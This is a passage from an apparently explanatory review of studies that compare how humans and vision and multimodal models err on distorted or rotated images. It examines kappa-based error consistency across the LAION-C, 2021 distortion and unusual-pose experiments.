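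Klein and colleagues also point out that the LAION-C results lack confidence intervals. With 11,400 images, the interval for a single pooled κ should be only about ±0.02, so random variation in which images were chosen matters much less here than the missing human reference and the pooling.

### Are the models' strategies less human?

Li and colleagues conclude that models now beat people by using "super-human strategies", and that better performance has come to mean less human-like vision. They argue this partly from the range of κ, which matches the range found for older models in 2021. An unchanged range supports their weaker conclusion that models have not become more human-like, but it is not evidence that they have become less so.

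Even the comparison with 2021 is rough, because the older averages, from 0.14 to 0.28, come from κ values calculated separately for each distortion strength. Pooling the strengths would normally raise κ, so if the LAION-C values are pooled, agreement at each strength may be lower than the matching ranges suggest. That would support the idea that models have become less human-like, but confirming it requires κ for each strength.

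The accuracies are more suggestive, because some models still name the object when people mostly can't. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest strength and 92% at the strongest, and the geometric shapes cover 62 to 93%. Li and colleagues think these models probably use whatever background remains visible, such as water around a boat. People can use backgrounds too, so models and people may differ in how well they use faint cues rather than in which cues they use. Replacing the background while leaving the visible parts of the object unchanged would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include this test.

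Some models probably extract information from these images that people do not. Repeated human answers to the same images would be needed to support the stronger claim that the most accurate models recognise objects by less human-like methods in general.

### Ordering distortions by human difficulty

In the 2021 data, everyone tested on a distortion saw the same images, so each image has answers from more than one person. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* uses these answers to compare 31 models with people across conditions that people find similarly difficult. A condition is one distortion at one strength. Its difficulty score is the change in people's average log-odds from undistorted images, divided by the spread of the results on undistorted images.

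The log-odds of an accuracy a are ln(a / (1 − a)), a scale that spreads out accuracies near 100%. The undistorted reference consists of 28 accuracies, one per person and dataset, with a mean log-odds of about 2.14 (an accuracy of 89%) and a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone got half the images right in some condition, their log-odds would be 0, and the condition's score would be (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6.

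The score makes it possible to compare distortions that look nothing alike. For example, one setting each of blur, high-pass filtering and the eidolon software lowers human accuracy by about the same amount. People performed above chance in 54 of the 65 distorted conditions. The other 11 make up the hardest of the four groups, called "extreme," which the researchers leave out when they compare models.

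The researchers plot κ for each group but don't list the values, so the table describes the pattern in words. The vision-language models here are versions of CLIP and a related model, BLIP.

| Difficulty for people | People with people | Convolutional networks with people | Transformers with people | Vision-language models with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: about as easy as undistorted images | Few errors to compare | Few errors to compare | Few errors to compare | Few errors to compare |
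| Near: moderately hard | Highest, and similar across distortions | Mostly above transformers, but not on blur | Mostly the lowest | Mostly above transformers |
| Far: very hard | Lower on most distortions but still high on low contrast | Mostly the lowest, near 0 on blur and uniform noise | Clearly ahead on eidolons | Especially high on blur |
| Extreme: at chance | Much lower than in the near and far groups | Not ranked | Not ranked | Not ranked |

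The paper's abstract says convolutional networks are closer to people at moderate difficulty, but its introduction says transformers are. The results support the abstract. In the near group, convolutional networks and vision-language models both ranked above transformers (p < 0.01). In the far group, transformers and vision-language models ranked about equally, and both ranked above convolutional networks (p < 0.01). These rankings combine κ with misclassification agreement, but convolutional networks and transformers are in the same order on most distortions when κ is plotted alone.

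No family reached the level of agreement between people in either group, and human–human κ was also higher than the values for almost all individual models. But on moderately hard images, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement. When they failed on the same image as a person, they gave the same wrong answer about as often as another person would. The researchers suggest that mild distortions can make an object resemble one particular other object, which misleads both people and some models.

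Agreement between people sometimes rose as the images became harder. Within the near group, κ between people rose slightly on high-pass and low-contrast images while their accuracy fell. The researchers think that mild distortion makes everyone fail on the same photographs, which were already ambiguous. In the far group, errors generally depended more on the person, but κ between people was exceptionally high on images at 5% of the original contrast. People agreed on which of these images they could recognise, but they rarely gave the same wrong answer to the rest.

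### What the differences between families mean

The models in these rankings differed in training as well as architecture. All the convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from standard ImageNet. The vision-language models learned from much larger collections of images and text, so we can't tell whether language or the additional images made their errors more like people's. The vision-language models with convolutional image encoders agreed with people more in the near group than in the far one, as the ordinary convolutional networks did. BLIP's agreement with people was unusually stable across both groups.

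The transformer group also contains an EfficientNet, which is convolutional. One misplaced model out of nine is unlikely to reverse a ranking, but it means the group's results don't reflect transformers alone.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* also tested whether related models have similar profiles, meaning that they agree with people on the same distortions and disagree on the rest. Two models from the same broad family had more similar profiles than two from different families, especially on very hard images. Among convolutional models, two ResNets were also more alike than a ResNet and a VGG. Among transformers, more closely related models were not reliably more similar. This test compares each model's agreement with people, so it doesn't show whether two models got the same images wrong.

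Accuracy may also explain some of the differences. The researchers say that transformers often matched or beat other architectures in accuracy while agreeing least with people on moderately hard images. If they were also further above human accuracy on those images, their maximum possible κ would have been lower. The paper's listed conditions also exclude cue-conflict, edge and silhouette images, on which a preference for texture had hurt convolutional networks most. The convolutional networks' good result on moderately hard images therefore applies mainly to pictures that still contain useful texture.

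### Viewing time and unusual poses

People's errors might differ from networks' because people have time for feedback between brain areas, which standard networks lack. If so, showing people an image very briefly should make their errors more like those of networks. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and networks on pictures of 51 objects, such as a violin or a fire engine, either upright or turned to an odd angle. The pictures were made from 3D models and had no background. For each picture, the person or network chose between two names for the object.

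Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, with a noise mask after each picture. Everyone later saw the same pictures without a time limit.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate on rotated objects as the networks, so this condition is well suited to comparing their errors. The networks still agreed with one another more than with people (p < 0.001), and examples from Ollikka and colleagues suggest why. Networks called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while people could see from its overall structure that it was not one. A jellyfish was easy for the networks to recognise but hard for people, who may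 have seen only a shape and colour that also fitted a lampshade.

This shows that people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds were as accurate as the networks but did not make the same errors. It doesn't show whether people's errors became more like the networks' as viewing time shrank, because Ollikka and colleagues calculated κ only for the 40-millisecond group. Comparing errors without a time limit would be of little use, since people then made almost none. The 2026 experiment by Klein, Brendel and Wichmann is better evidence on this question because it varied viewing time, and it found no increase in similarity between people's errors and the networks' at shorter times.

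The κ values in the pose experiment are also imprecise. With 96 rotated pictures, κ for two independent observers could easily fall anywhere between −0.20 and 0.20. Each person saw only a third of the pictures, so Ollikka and colleagues combined the answers of three people at a time to get four complete sets. In their significance test, they counted every pairing of the five networks with these four sets as a separate case. The same sets appear in many pairs, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

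Guessing also limits what κ can show here. With two possible answers, 69.8% accuracy is what we would expect if people recognised about 40% of the pictures and guessed on the rest. Two people who recognised exactly the same pictures would then have a κ of only about 0.28, because they would guess correctly on different pictures. Ollikka and colleagues indeed describe people's errors as less predictable than the networks'.

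The choice of pictures also favoured agreement between networks. Another network, EfficientNet, had got about half of the rotated pictures wrong, and its wrong answer became the alternative name. The five tested networks got 80.0% of the pictures right when EfficientNet had succeeded and 54.2% when it had failed. That difference alone would give two otherwise independent networks a κ of about 0.08. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets, even with limited time.

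### Multimodal models

Ollikka and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images in text, but reported only their accuracy. On rotated objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7% right, about the same as people without a time limit. GPT-4o got 84.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini may be better at recognizing the objects, or it may have seen them in training, since 3D models of them were available online.

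Accuracy was lower on pictures that EfficientNet had got wrong than on those it had got right. The drop was 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 for GPT-4o and less than 5 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 26 for the five vision networks. This suggests that some multimodal models still had trouble with the same pictures as ordinary vision networks, but Gemini made too few errors for its result to be very informative.

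On LAION-C, GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both better than the average person. Li and colleagues show examples in which the two models describe things that aren't in the picture, or name an object on one of the stickers and miss the scene behind it. These errors look quite unlike human mistakes, but a handful of chosen examples isn't enough to estimate how often they occur.

All of these multimodal models date from 2024 and have long been superseded. A limited search found no κ values between people and multimodal models released in 2025 or 2026. Newer comparisons with people measure other things. For example, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares older and newer models with people on scene understanding. It finds that multimodal models now make about as few errors on pictures of complex social behaviour as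 on ordinary photographs, and it sorts the errors into types, such as failing to detect an object or inventing one. A person and a model could make the same number of each type of error on entirely different pictures, so these counts don't measure error consistency.

In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people were still far more accurate than GPT-5. On the problems with the fewest labels (five to ten), people were right 86.5% of the time and GPT-5 at most 38.2%. With that gap, κ could not exceed 0.18 even if GPT-5 was right only on problems that people also got right. A useful comparison of errors would need a task on which people and a current model each get perhaps half to three-quarters of the images right, with several people answering each image.
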